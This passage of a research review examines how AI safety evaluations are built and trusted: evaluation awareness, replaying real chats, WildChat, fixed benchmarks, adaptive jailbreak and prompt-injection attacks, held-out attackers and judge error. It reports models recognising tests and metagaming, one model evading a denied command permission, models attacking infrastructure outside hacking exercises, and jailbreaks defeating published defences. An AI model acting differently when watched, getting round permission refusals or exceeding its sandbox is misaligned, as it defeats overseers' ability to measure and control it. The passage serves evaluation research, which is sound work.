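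| Source of the conversation | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

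Scheming here means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend, and reward hacking means getting a good grade by cheating. On all three measures, the simulated conversations were close to real ones and far from the alignment tests. The model had few signs that a conversation was simulated, since the users' messages were real and only the last reply was new.

However, none of these tests was a list of harmful requests like HarmBench. The model's reasoning suggested that it mostly recognised them by their format, such as exam-style questions or instructions to produce a file with a standard name. The figures are strong evidence that models recognise exams, but they don't show how often a model would recognise one openly harmful sentence from a benchmark. OpenAI also notes in its announcement that many of its own traditional tests use production traffic and avoid the problem.

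A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. For example, it can know that a mathematics problem comes from a competition and still solve it in the usual way. The evidence of an effect is stronger for alignment tests. OpenAI says that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some of them. Williams and colleagues had a monitor rate, from 0 to 4, how much thoughts about being evaluated affected the model's decisions. The average was 1.14 in the tests for scheming and below 0.001 in real use. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, which may not reveal the true cause of a decision.

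The problem may grow with more training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn reports that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model in one training run.

Replaying real conversations may not remain a complete solution. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and reported the results in the GPT-6 Astra card. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Several older models produced the originals, so the gap between Astra's replays and the originals could come from Astra rather than from flaws in the simulation. But another language model simulated the tools, and its mistakes could have revealed that the replay was a test. A judge shown a simulated and an original conversation side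 by side mistook Astra's simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol (34 versus 73). The difference remained when OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had mentioned a test, but this filter would miss any task where a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

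### Public conversations as a substitute

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether a public collection of conversations could substitute for private ones that researchers can't see. They used WildChat, a set of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators had offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let them publish the transcripts.

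Sheahan and Carroll randomly sampled about 100,000 of these conversations and had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies. A judge checked the replies for 19 categories of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with OpenAI's private production rates. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. Even with this wide margin, the predictions could still separate common failures from rare ones, because the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude.

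As with the private data, some of that correlation must reflect behaviours common in every model. Sheahan and Carroll therefore also ranked the models within each category. The average correlation between WildChat's ranking and the production ranking was 0.57, so the old conversations captured some differences between models. WildChat's overall ranking of models from several companies also closely matched one from Petri, a tool that generates artificial conversations.

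In a narrower comparison of three models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 1.75-fold with recent private conversations and 2.44-fold with WildChat. Predictions based on WildChat were correct about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy helps an outsider with no other information, but it is too low to establish which of two similarly performing models is better.

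WildChat did much worse on behaviour connected with agentic work, in which the model uses tools and takes many steps. Errors in the six most agentic categories, which include lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, were about 37 times larger than in the others, probably because few people used chatbots that way in 2023. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting. All the categories of disallowed content are in the group with smaller errors, so WildChat is more useful for the kinds of harm that safety benchmarks usually cover.

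An outside researcher also can't read the model's private reasoning, as OpenAI's judge could. Withholding this reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, as one would expect, because the model is hiding something it has just written in its private reasoning.

### What the sample leaves out

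Real conversations are a poor source of evidence about very rare harms. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. A product with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures a day. OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests for these harms, including some tests with held-out attackers.

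As a compromise, Williams and colleagues suggest that future evaluators could deliberately sample more conversations from dangerous subjects, then give each one less weight in the final estimate. If a subject makes up 0.1% of traffic and 50% of the sample, its failure rate would count for 0.1% of the total. Evaluators could then include many hard cases and still estimate the failure rate in production, as long as they knew how likely each conversation was to be sampled. They can't correct the Production Benchmarks this way, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty and hasn't published those probabilities. The method also wouldn't help with a danger that arises only from a new ability, since nobody has yet sent the messages that would trigger it.

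The sample also omits many users. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, conversations with file attachments, and requests sent through other companies' products. These exclusions protect privacy or reflect technical limits, but they may bias the results. Someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to opt out of data sharing or use a temporary chat. If many do, the measured rates of help with wrongdoing will be too low, and a larger sample of the remaining users won't correct them. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how large the effect is.

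Replaying a conversation also keeps the user's messages the same, whereas a real user who is refused may rephrase the request, and one who gets a helpful answer may ask for more. The simulation stops after one new reply, and the earlier replies come from the old model. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Even so, the method probably works best when the new model resembles the old one, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that it would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

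OpenAI supplies the conversations, defines misbehaviour and runs the judge, which is one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking. Using the same judge before and after a release makes the comparison fair, but the forecast and the later measurement could agree and both be wrong. Even small errors matter at such low rates. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the measured rate will be about 20 per 100,000. The researchers say they validated their judges for earlier system cards, but that the results may still be imperfect.

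Sheahan and Carroll raise a related worry about their comparison with other companies' models, which is that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with a different judge, o3, and got almost the same ranking. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a preference shared by both judges. Another company's model could judge the WildChat replies, since those conversations are public. For the private conversations, outsiders have only the totals OpenAI chooses to publish, unless they recruit people to write their own prompts.

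## The view that safety tests need not resemble ordinary use

Some evaluators argue that safety tests can do without real conversations, or prompts that sound like them. A company choosing between two chatbots wants to know which is safer and may not care exactly how often either one fails, so a fixed list of author-written prompts may be enough. A developer worried about chemical weapons wants to know whether a determined person could get help with one, however oddly that person words the request. That test needs attackers who keep trying until the model fails.

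### What a fixed list is good for

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues complained in *HELM Safety* (2024) that developers mostly reported safety results on narrow sets of benchmarks they had chosen themselves. Readers couldn't compare one company's figures with another's. Kaiyom and colleagues responded by running the same five benchmarks on 24 models. Artificial Analysis introduced a newer index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), which likewise applies four public evaluations to every model and adds an adversarial test of the company's own.

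Such comparisons can survive unrealistic wording. AILuminate, the benchmark that Galisai and colleagues rewrote in literary styles, grades most models by a ratio, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, define as

relative ratio = model's unsafe rate / reference system's unsafe rate

The reference rate comes from small open models that do well on the benchmark. A model is graded "Good" if its unsafe rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate, "Fair" if it is between 1.5 and 3 times, and "Poor" if it is higher. If a model fails on 4% of prompts and the reference on 2%, blunter wording that halved both rates would leave the ratio at 2 and the grade at "Fair". The top grade instead requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%, whatever the reference rate, so blunter wording would make it easier to reach.

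The ratio is stable only if wording affects all models in the same proportion, which the literary rewrites did not.

Fixed lists are also good at catching regressions, which are old failures that return in a new version. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company retested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks it had found in previous testing periods. Stale wording is not a problem here because the developer wants to know whether a particular failure has returned, and a fresh sample of prompts could miss it by chance.

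For severe harms that hardly anyone asks about, evaluators may have to write the prompts themselves. A request for help with a chemical weapon could be too rare to appear in a random sample of conversations and still matter more than everything in the sample. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests models on chemistry where the same answer could support either legitimate research or harm. US government specialists helped decide which subjects the questions should cover. Their knowledge of chemistry matters more to such a test than whether the questions resemble what the average user asks.

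Evaluators can also publish a fixed list of prompts, which they can't do with private conversations, so other researchers can rerun the test and check the judge's decisions. But developers can also train on whatever is published.

### The agreement between WildChat and Petri

The best evidence that artificial prompts can rank models correctly comes from researchers who wanted to show the value of real ones. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. They then had an OpenAI model flag anything misaligned in each final reply, without giving it a list of categories. They compared the results with published scores from Anthropic's Petri, which uses artificial multi-turn conversations to test for deception, help with misuse, resistance to oversight and other serious misbehaviour.

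Eleven models appeared in both sets of results. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Sheahan and Carroll found a correlation of 0.973, and both tests ranked the same model higher in 53 of the 55 pairs. If there were no ties, these figures imply that eight models had the same place in both rankings, one differed by two places and two by one.

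Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. WildChat may pick up a broad safety signal that also applies to the high-stakes behaviour Petri tests for. Or Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common failings, such as complying too readily or making things up, in which case both tests measure a model's general quality. They call the second explanation more cautious and say they don't know which is right.

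The defence of artificial tests is stronger if they agree with tests that resemble ordinary use because both detect a general disposition to behave safely. One kind of test can then stand in for the other. If they agree because both mainly count common failings, the agreement is weak evidence about rare and severe harms, which are among the best reasons for writing artificial prompts.

The two tests may also have ranked the models similarly only because newer models generally did better on both. Any two measures that improve over time will rank a mix of old and new models in a similar order, so comparing models released within a few months of one another would be a stricter check. The result also doesn't directly support using a fixed list like HarmBench, because Petri adapts its conversations to the model's replies and few WildChat users ask for anything harmful. Two tests can also rank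 models identically even if the models fail 1% of the time on one and 30% on the other.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed results from eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained most of the variation between models. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate a model's full score, which cuts the cost of testing by 97% to 99%.

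This helps anyone who wants an inexpensive comparison, but it also means that many of the items add little. The benchmarks may produce similar rankings partly because their authors write alike. Rankings that match for that reason may not hold when the wording changes, as Golchin and Wetter's fictional rewrites showed.

### Public and hidden prompts in AILuminate

MLCommons tries to get the benefits of publishing its AILuminate benchmark without letting developers learn the test. The benchmark has a practice set for developers and a confidential official set for grading. Each contains 12,000 English prompts, with 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard. Ghosh and colleagues describe 10% of the practice set as public and the rest as available on request, but MLCommons now describes all 12,000 as public on its website. The organisers also keep reserve prompts that they can rotate into the official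 set.

MLCommons hired three suppliers to write the prompts, rather than using prompts from model developers or users, and each supplier provided about a third. According to Toloka's *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*, one company involved curated 12,000 prompts in English and French. The contracts required new prompts, but suppliers could produce variants of their own seed prompts and use language models if they recorded it. Fifteen volunteers then checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism, or at most 750 prompts across four languages.

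Hiding the official prompts prevents a developer from training on the exact questions. It does much less to prevent a model from learning the suppliers' habits, because MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool. If one supplier tends to open its fraud prompts with the same phrase, that phrase will be about as common in both sets. A model that has learned from the practice set to refuse prompts with that phrase will also do well on the official set. Its scores on the two sets could match even if it failed on everyone else's wording. Geva and colleagues' proposal that different people should write the training and test sets would fix this. MLCommons had three suppliers, so it could have kept one supplier's prompts entirely for the official set.

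In a questionnaire on the benchmark's possible failures, Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the risk that writers favour their own vocabulary and topics. They also say they did not collect prompts from deployed systems or compare theirs with production traffic. They write that using real conversations would be "almost impossible" because of privacy and the nature of the prompts. The work with WildChat suggests that this is too pessimistic for common harms, though probably right for the rarest.

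The benchmark represents "naive" users, who ask for harmful content directly, and "knowledgeable" users, who know a little about safeguards and may offer a simple pretext. It does not represent experts who revise their prompts in response to the model's replies, and Ghosh and colleagues expect that such experts would get unsafe responses substantially more often. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automated revision. When MLCommons later tested 39 models on a draft jailbreak benchmark, none did as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test. However, the ordinary scores for text came from 1,200 prompts in MLCommons' public demonstration set, which developers could have seen.

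### When the user is an attacker

Security researchers have a different reason for setting average phrasing aside. Someone who wants help with a serious crime can keep rewording the request, so what matters is whether any wording works. Let W be the share of harmful requests for which at least one wording can draw an unsafe response. Then, for any source of wordings D,

R(D) ≤ W

because a request that no wording can unlock adds nothing to R(D). If an evaluator could show that W was 1%, the unsafe rate would be at most 1% for benchmark authors, ordinary users and attackers alike. Nobody would need to study natural phrasing.

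Nobody can try every wording, so a red-teaming exercise gives only a minimum for W. If that minimum is 90%, ordinary failures could still be rare or common, and the inequality doesn't help predict them. The argument also fits self-harm less well than some other harms, because a person who asks about it may be vulnerable and usually isn't trying to defeat a safeguard.

The rule that a defence should face an attacker who knows how it works is an old one in computer security. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which concerns attacks on image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one that someone constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence. Many later researchers who built defences for language models tested them only on existing attacks. Two teams repeated the tests with more capable attackers:

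| | Li and colleagues, 2024 | Nasr and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Experienced professional red-teamers | Automated attackers adapted to the defences, and more than 500 people in an online competition |
| Defences tested | 4 | 12 |
| Attack success rate reported earlier | Single digits | Near zero for most |
| Attack success rate achieved | Above 70% | Above 90% for most |

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) came from a team mainly at Scale AI, which runs red-teaming projects commercially. Most of the team's attackers had already tested pre-release versions of at least three leading models. They tried to elicit 240 HarmBench behaviours despite four defences, all applied to Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Up to three people tried each behaviour independently, for at most 30 minutes each, and could hold a full conversation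 with the model. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

Three of the defences were open, so the team could run six automated attacks on them. People's success rate across behaviours was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of the six attacks combined. The fourth defence, CYGNET, had an attack success rate of 0% in its creators' paper and 70.4% here. It had resisted automated attacks better than RR, one of the open defences, but people broke it more often than RR. This counts against the claim that an unrealistic test is still reliable for comparing defences, since automated attacks ranked these two in the opposite order from human attacks.

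About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench took more than one turn, while every automated attack had a single turn. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the humans' advantage came from the extra turns rather than from skill. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly, and note that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. For each one, they chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work and gave it a large computing budget. Two of the defences had attack success rates as low as 1% on a benchmark's static attacks, which are fixed in advance, but above 95% against adaptive attacks. For a third defence, the rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The most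 resistant of four filters that screen for malicious text still let 71% of attacks through.

Most of these results concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, so they are only indirect evidence about users who make harmful requests. But two of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and adaptive attackers succeeded against them 98% and 100% of the time on HarmBench requests. In a selected set of scenarios from the human competition, participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 69% for an automated attack. One success by any of several hundred people was enough, so we can learn a good deal about W from the 100% but very little about one person's chances.

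### Attackers have habits too

A static set of attacks also consists of prompts its authors wrote, so it reflects the attacks they thought of. Nasr and colleagues criticise the common practice of testing defences on known jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. Designers often use known attacks when building a defence, so good results may show only that it has learned those examples. In Nasr and colleagues' experience, defences whose only reported evidence is a near-zero attack success rate on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. A Google paper on prompt injection, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), is less critical, treating static attacks as a valuable baseline that often fails to account for an attacker's ability to adapt.

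Live attackers also have habits. According to a case study in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Red Teaming* (2023), results from manual testing vary with the tester's creativity, which could leave critical gaps. Li and colleagues' red-teamers were all native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees. They had the same training and sorted their successful attacks using the same list of tactics. They chose their own wording but took their goals from HarmBench.

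Automated attackers can be even narrower. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier methods usually produced attacks that were either varied or effective, but not both. An attacker program that gets credit only for success is rewarded for repeating whatever worked last time, so a thousand of its prompts may contain only a few ideas.

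### Held-out attackers

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra include a partial remedy. For its static jailbreak tests, OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity harms. Half the prompts in each test came from a held-out attacker, one that produced none of Astra's training data. OpenAI also ran adaptive attackers that could respond to Astra over several turns. These were also held out and, by OpenAI's account, quite different from the attackers used in training. To succeed in the multi-turn tests, Astra had to avoid giving unsafe help in all n attempts, which is much harder than doing well on average. OpenAI ran all the tests without the additional safeguards that protect the deployed product.

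With a held-out attacker, OpenAI can check whether Astra has learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only the style of the attacker it trained against. The most informative figure is the difference in refusal rates between the two halves of the test. If a model refused 99% of prompts from the familiar attacker and 81% from the held-out one, the average of 90% would hide the problem. High refusal rates on both halves would be evidence that the training had generalised, and Astra's overall rates were high.

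Comparisons with older models are less informative, for the same reason as on the Production Benchmarks. OpenAI had instructed the attackers to jailbreak past GPT models, and says it therefore expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to have lower refusal rates.

A held-out attacker from the same company may also miss the same attacks that the training attacker missed. Suppose 100 attacks can get past a model's safeguards. The training attacker finds 60 of them, and the developer blocks exactly those. If a held-out attacker finds 50 of the original 100 independently of the first, about 30 of them will be blocked and 20 will still work. Its success rate will be about 40%, which matches the share of the original attacks that still work. But if the two attackers tend to find the same attacks, 45 of the 50 might be blocked. The success rate would then be 10%, although 40 of the original 100 attacks still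 work.

It is unknown how much OpenAI's attackers overlap in this way. They could share underlying models, instructions, a definition of harm and a judge, and the staff who built them could share ideas about what an attack looks like. OpenAI's statement that the multi-turn attackers were quite different is reassuring, but only outsiders can test for habits that all of the company's staff share.

OpenAI separated tests from training in a similar way when it measured alignment, which here mainly means whether a model respects limits on its work. According to the card, OpenAI built two tests after Astra had finished training. In one, after a second model refused permission for a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, which measures how models react to warnings and denied access at work, unwanted persistence fell from 64% of runs to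 19%.

Another test checks whether a model attacks nearby infrastructure when its assigned hacking exercise is too difficult. OpenAI developed it after an incident involving earlier models. The company says it did not build training environments to target this test, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in training generally. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

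A developer that builds a test after training can't have trained the model on it, but still chooses which situations to include. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote its own test of a similar danger, using simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The company's and AISI's tests differ in several ways, and Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so the 12% isn't a forecast of real behaviour. Still, AISI found a substantial failure rate for a kind of behaviour on which the company's own test had found no failures.

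Tests that use outside attackers can also compare models on equal terms, as defenders of fixed lists want. Gray Swan runs public red-teaming competitions and draws on them for the attacks in its own tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for each model but keeps the test items private. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions and compared what the attacks cost, so the models didn't all need to receive the same sentences.

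## Whether a reworded request is still the same request

A phrasing gap is the difference between a model's responses to the same request in different words. If the rewording also changes what the person is asking for, the comparison is no longer valid, because a model that refuses a harmful request and answers a milder one is behaving as it should. Researchers disagree about safety scores partly because they disagree about when this has happened. Golchin and Wetter maintain that their fictional rewrites keep the original aim. A sceptic could reply that models answered the rewrites because they had become requests for fiction.

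A user might say he is writing a play and ask a model for a doctor's note to use as a prop. The model might write a realistic note that he could hand to his own manager, or a comic letter from a physician to an imaginary king. Both fulfill the request, but only the realistic note could deceive an employer. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the reworded prompt still asks for the harmful thing, and whether the answer would help someone who wanted to do the harm.

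When a rewording changes the user's stated purpose, it can be hard to say whether the request is still the same. *DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write fallacious arguments, gave models the same 80 claims in several framings. GPT-5.5's refusal rate differed by nearly 100 percentage points between a coaching framing and one in which the user announced an intention to manipulate people. That intention is relevant to whether the model should help, so refusing is a reasonable response. Purpose matters less when the answer would be dangerous for anyone to have, as with instructions for a chemical weapon.

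### The scoring of the fictional rewrites

GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests for Golchin and Wetter and judged the responses. If it misclassified an invented scene as keeping the original aim, it could make the same mistake when judging the answer. The judging setup gave some protection against this, because GPT-5.1 was given the answer and a description of the original aim but not the rewrite, and an answer that no longer served that aim was supposed to get a safer rating. But the paper reports no separate check, by people or by another model, of whether the rewrites asked for the same thing.

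The hand-written examples that guided the rewriting suggest that it would have been useful to check whether each reworded request was still the same request. In some examples, a one-sentence request became a long brief listing what the answer should cover, which added requirements the original didn't have. Another example added a protective purpose that the original lacked.

The scoring rules also differed, because only responses to the rewrites had to be practical as well as unsafe. That is nominally stricter, but the judge was also told to consider how someone could adapt fictional details for real misuse. The lowest passing grade for practicality covers ideas that are "not immediately operational" and need further development. The results combine the three passing grades, so readers can't tell how many answers only just passed.

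The difference in rules probably explains little of the rise in failures. Most of the original prompts presumably drew refusals, which are safe under any rule. For errors by the judge to explain the whole gap, it would have had to wrongly count about 84 of every 100 rewrites as successes on AdvBench, and about 69 of every 100 on HarmBench.

Golchin and Wetter checked the judge against three human experts, who labelled 100 randomly chosen responses:

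| Label | Judge's agreement with the majority of experts | 95% confidence interval | Average agreement between two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 90% | 83 to 95% | 82% |
| Practical or not | 94% | 89 to 98% | 77.33% |

They conclude that the judge is a reliable substitute for experts, partly because it agreed with the majority more often than the experts agreed with one another. That comparison flatters the judge, since a majority vote removes some of each person's errors. An average agreement of 82% between pairs means that the experts were unanimous on 73 responses and split two to one on 27. The average expert therefore agreed with the majority 91% of the time, about as often as the judge did. On practicality, the same calculation gives 89% for the average expert, so there the judge did do better. (An expert's own vote counts towards the majority, which helps the experts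 a little.)

High percentages are also easy to reach when nearly every response gets the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far two raters' agreement exceeds what they would reach by chance if each kept using the labels at their usual rates:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and the expert majority each called 88% of the responses unsafe, which is close to the average for the AdvBench rewrites, they would agree 79% of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only about 0.53. Golchin and Wetter left kappa out because they consider it uninformative when one label dominates. That is a fair reason, but they don't report how common each label was, so readers can't work out how much better than chance the judge did.

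The experts labelled answers. Their agreement supports the judge's labels, but it is only indirect evidence that the rewrites preserved the requests.

No group of prompts had neutral wording alone or a fictional setting alone, so the results can't show how much refusals depend on alarming words.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) shows one way to separate context from wording. The researchers found that small models refused more often when a prompt claimed the authority of a lawyer or a supreme court. They then paraphrased the claim, keeping its length and style, and retested it on the category that drew the most refusals. The models still refused far more often than they did without such a claim, so the effect came from the claimed authority. The size of the effect still varied with the wording. Paraphrasing the lawyer's claim hardly changed how often a Llama model refused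 (11 or 12 times out of 200 with either wording), but it raised refusals by another model, Apertus, from 34 to 57.

### Checks on plainer rewordings

Zhou and colleagues checked both the judge and the rewordings. They used a Claude model as the judge and tested only other companies' models. The judge's kappa with a human annotator was 0.86 on unsafe responses and 0.91 on refusals.

Agreement with a second model was weaker. GPT-4o labeled 250 of the same responses, and its labels matched Claude's on 95.2% of them, but kappa was only 0.67 because most responses were safe. One model labeled 21 responses unsafe and the other 19, but these figures imply that their labels matched on only 14 of the 26 responses that at least one labeled unsafe.

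Such disagreements matter more when a request counts as failed if any wording fails than when results are averaged, because one wrong label is enough to add a failure. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies at random, about 4% of requests that always got safe replies would appear to fail in at least one of four rewordings. The team reported that 5.4% to 13.0% of seed requests failed only after rewording. No labels changed when the team resent the original prompts, which suggests that random errors are rarer than in this example, but there could still be errors tied to a particular wording.

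Claude also rated whether each rewording kept the intent of the original:

| Rewording | Intent preserved |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91.9% |
| Chinese translation | 93.8% |
| English with Chinese noun phrases | 94.1% |
| Indirect or hypothetical question | 82.4% |

When Zhou and colleagues counted only the wordings that kept the intent, the union fell from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not change for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. Changes in intent therefore explain little of the effect, at least if Claude's ratings are right. Claude rated both intent and harm, so misreading a prompt could affect both ratings, and the team acknowledges that an independent judge should repeat them.

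Softening a request can create or hide a phrasing gap, depending on what the judge counts. A helpful answer to a softened question lowered the unsafe rate that Zhou and colleagues measured, but it would have raised Karne's rate, which counted any compliance. This may be one reason indirect wording had such different effects in the two experiments.

Even so, softening is unlikely to explain all of Karne's result. Suppose 17.6% of his indirect prompts had lost their original intent, as in the table above, and Gemma answered every one of them. It would still have answered 226 of the other 533 requests (42%), compared with at most 60 (11%) in their original wording.

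### The human review of the VEILED-SH rewrites

The best evidence on how often a careful rewrite changes a message comes from *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of indirect expressions of suicide, self-harm and distress, mostly from Singaporean sources. It keeps some forum posts in their original wording. Language models rewrote other messages for a counselling chat, a search box or a triage form, with instructions to preserve the facts and the level of risk. A rewrite failed on severity if it turned vague distress into an acute crisis or made a crisis sound less serious.

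Two of the researchers compared 270 rewrites with their sources without knowing which model had written each rewrite. After weighting the results to represent the full set, they found that 10.1% of rewrites failed to preserve severity, with an interval of 6.3% to 14.4%. An automated judge had earlier estimated failure rates of 2.0% to 4.0% for the three chosen rewriting models. Tan and colleagues had excluded any model above 5%, so a human review at the selection stage might have excluded some or all of the three.

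Part of the difference probably comes from the procedure. The team tried 22 configurations and kept those that did well with the judge, which favours models that got lucky scores. A rewrite that both people reviewed also counted as a failure if either of them objected. Even people find it hard to decide whether two messages are equally serious. The reviewers agreed poorly on severity, with a kappa of 0.315 on the 90 rewrites they both reviewed, so the 10.1% is itself uncertain.

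These were expressions of distress, and a request for malware may be easier to reword faithfully than a hint about suicide. But if one rewrite in ten changes the request, how much that matters depends on the size of the gap. The error could explain all of a 5-point gap. On AdvBench, though, even if 10% of the rewrites had lost their original aim and all of those had counted as successes, the success rate on the rest would still be about 86%.

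### How judges err on reworded prompts

A reworded request can keep the exact meaning of the original and still draw a useless answer. In 2024, Souly and colleagues found that the automated judges then in use rated jailbreaks as considerably more successful than humans did. Jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make it less capable, so it agreed to help and then gave a poor answer.

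*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six newer automated judges on responses that people had labelled. One of the datasets contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to disguised requests, with all refusals removed. People counted 73 of them (22%) as successful jailbreaks. A judge that treated every non-refusal as a success would have reported more than four times as many.

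The newer judges did much better than that. Mu's accuracy figures imply that the StrongREJECT rubric counted about 80 successes and the JailbreakBench judge, one of the weaker ones, about 85. These totals are close to 73 partly because the judges also missed some real successes, which offset some of the false ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is far more pessimistic. The researchers sent HarmBench requests to four open models, directly and through four kinds of attack, and kept the responses that a StrongREJECT judge labelled harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts, but its description of the ratings fits this reading.) On a balanced subset, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

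The researchers left out every response the first judge had called safe, including the plain refusals that judges usually label correctly, so their results don't show that judges are right half the time on all responses. The results are better evidence about how much to trust a "harmful" label. The researchers suggest multiplying an attack success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its "harmful" labels that people confirm. If only 22% of GPT-5.1's "harmful" labels were right, the AdvBench success rate after fictional rewriting would fall from 87.54% to about 19%, still well above the 3.86% for the original prompts. The experts' 90% agreement suggests that GPT-5.1 did far better than this.

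Having several judges vote may not help much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Judges can also disagree widely. On *MultiBreak* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark, two recent judges gave attack success rates about 30% apart for each of two models.

Judge errors distort the phrasing gap most when they are more common for one kind of wording. If r is the true unsafe rate, s the share of unsafe responses the judge catches and f the share of safe responses it wrongly flags, then

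measured rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

If the judge catches the same share of unsafe responses and wrongly flags the same share of safe ones for both wordings, its errors make the gap look smaller than it is. But if its error rates differ between wordings, they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the true rate of unsafe responses is 4% for both wordings and the judge catches 90% of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe responses to the original prompts and 20% of safe responses to the rewrites, the measured rates are 4.6% and 22.8%, a gap of 18 points. False alarms could easily be more common on rewrites if these draw more long, evasive answers, which are harder to label than refusals.

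Fiction can also make judges miss harm. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model retell existing responses as stories. A human annotator's labels for the stories matched the original ones, but HarmBench's judge now missed 36% of the harmful responses, up from 12%. Two of the other three judges also missed more, while Llama Guard missed slightly fewer. The test used only 50 harmful responses, so the increase for HarmBench's judge is 12 responses. Still, the result gives Golchin and Wetter a reason for telling their judge to look past the fictional setting. We can't know whether that instruction corrected an error or introduced one unless experts rate both sets of responses by the same rule.

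### An experiment that would separate the explanations

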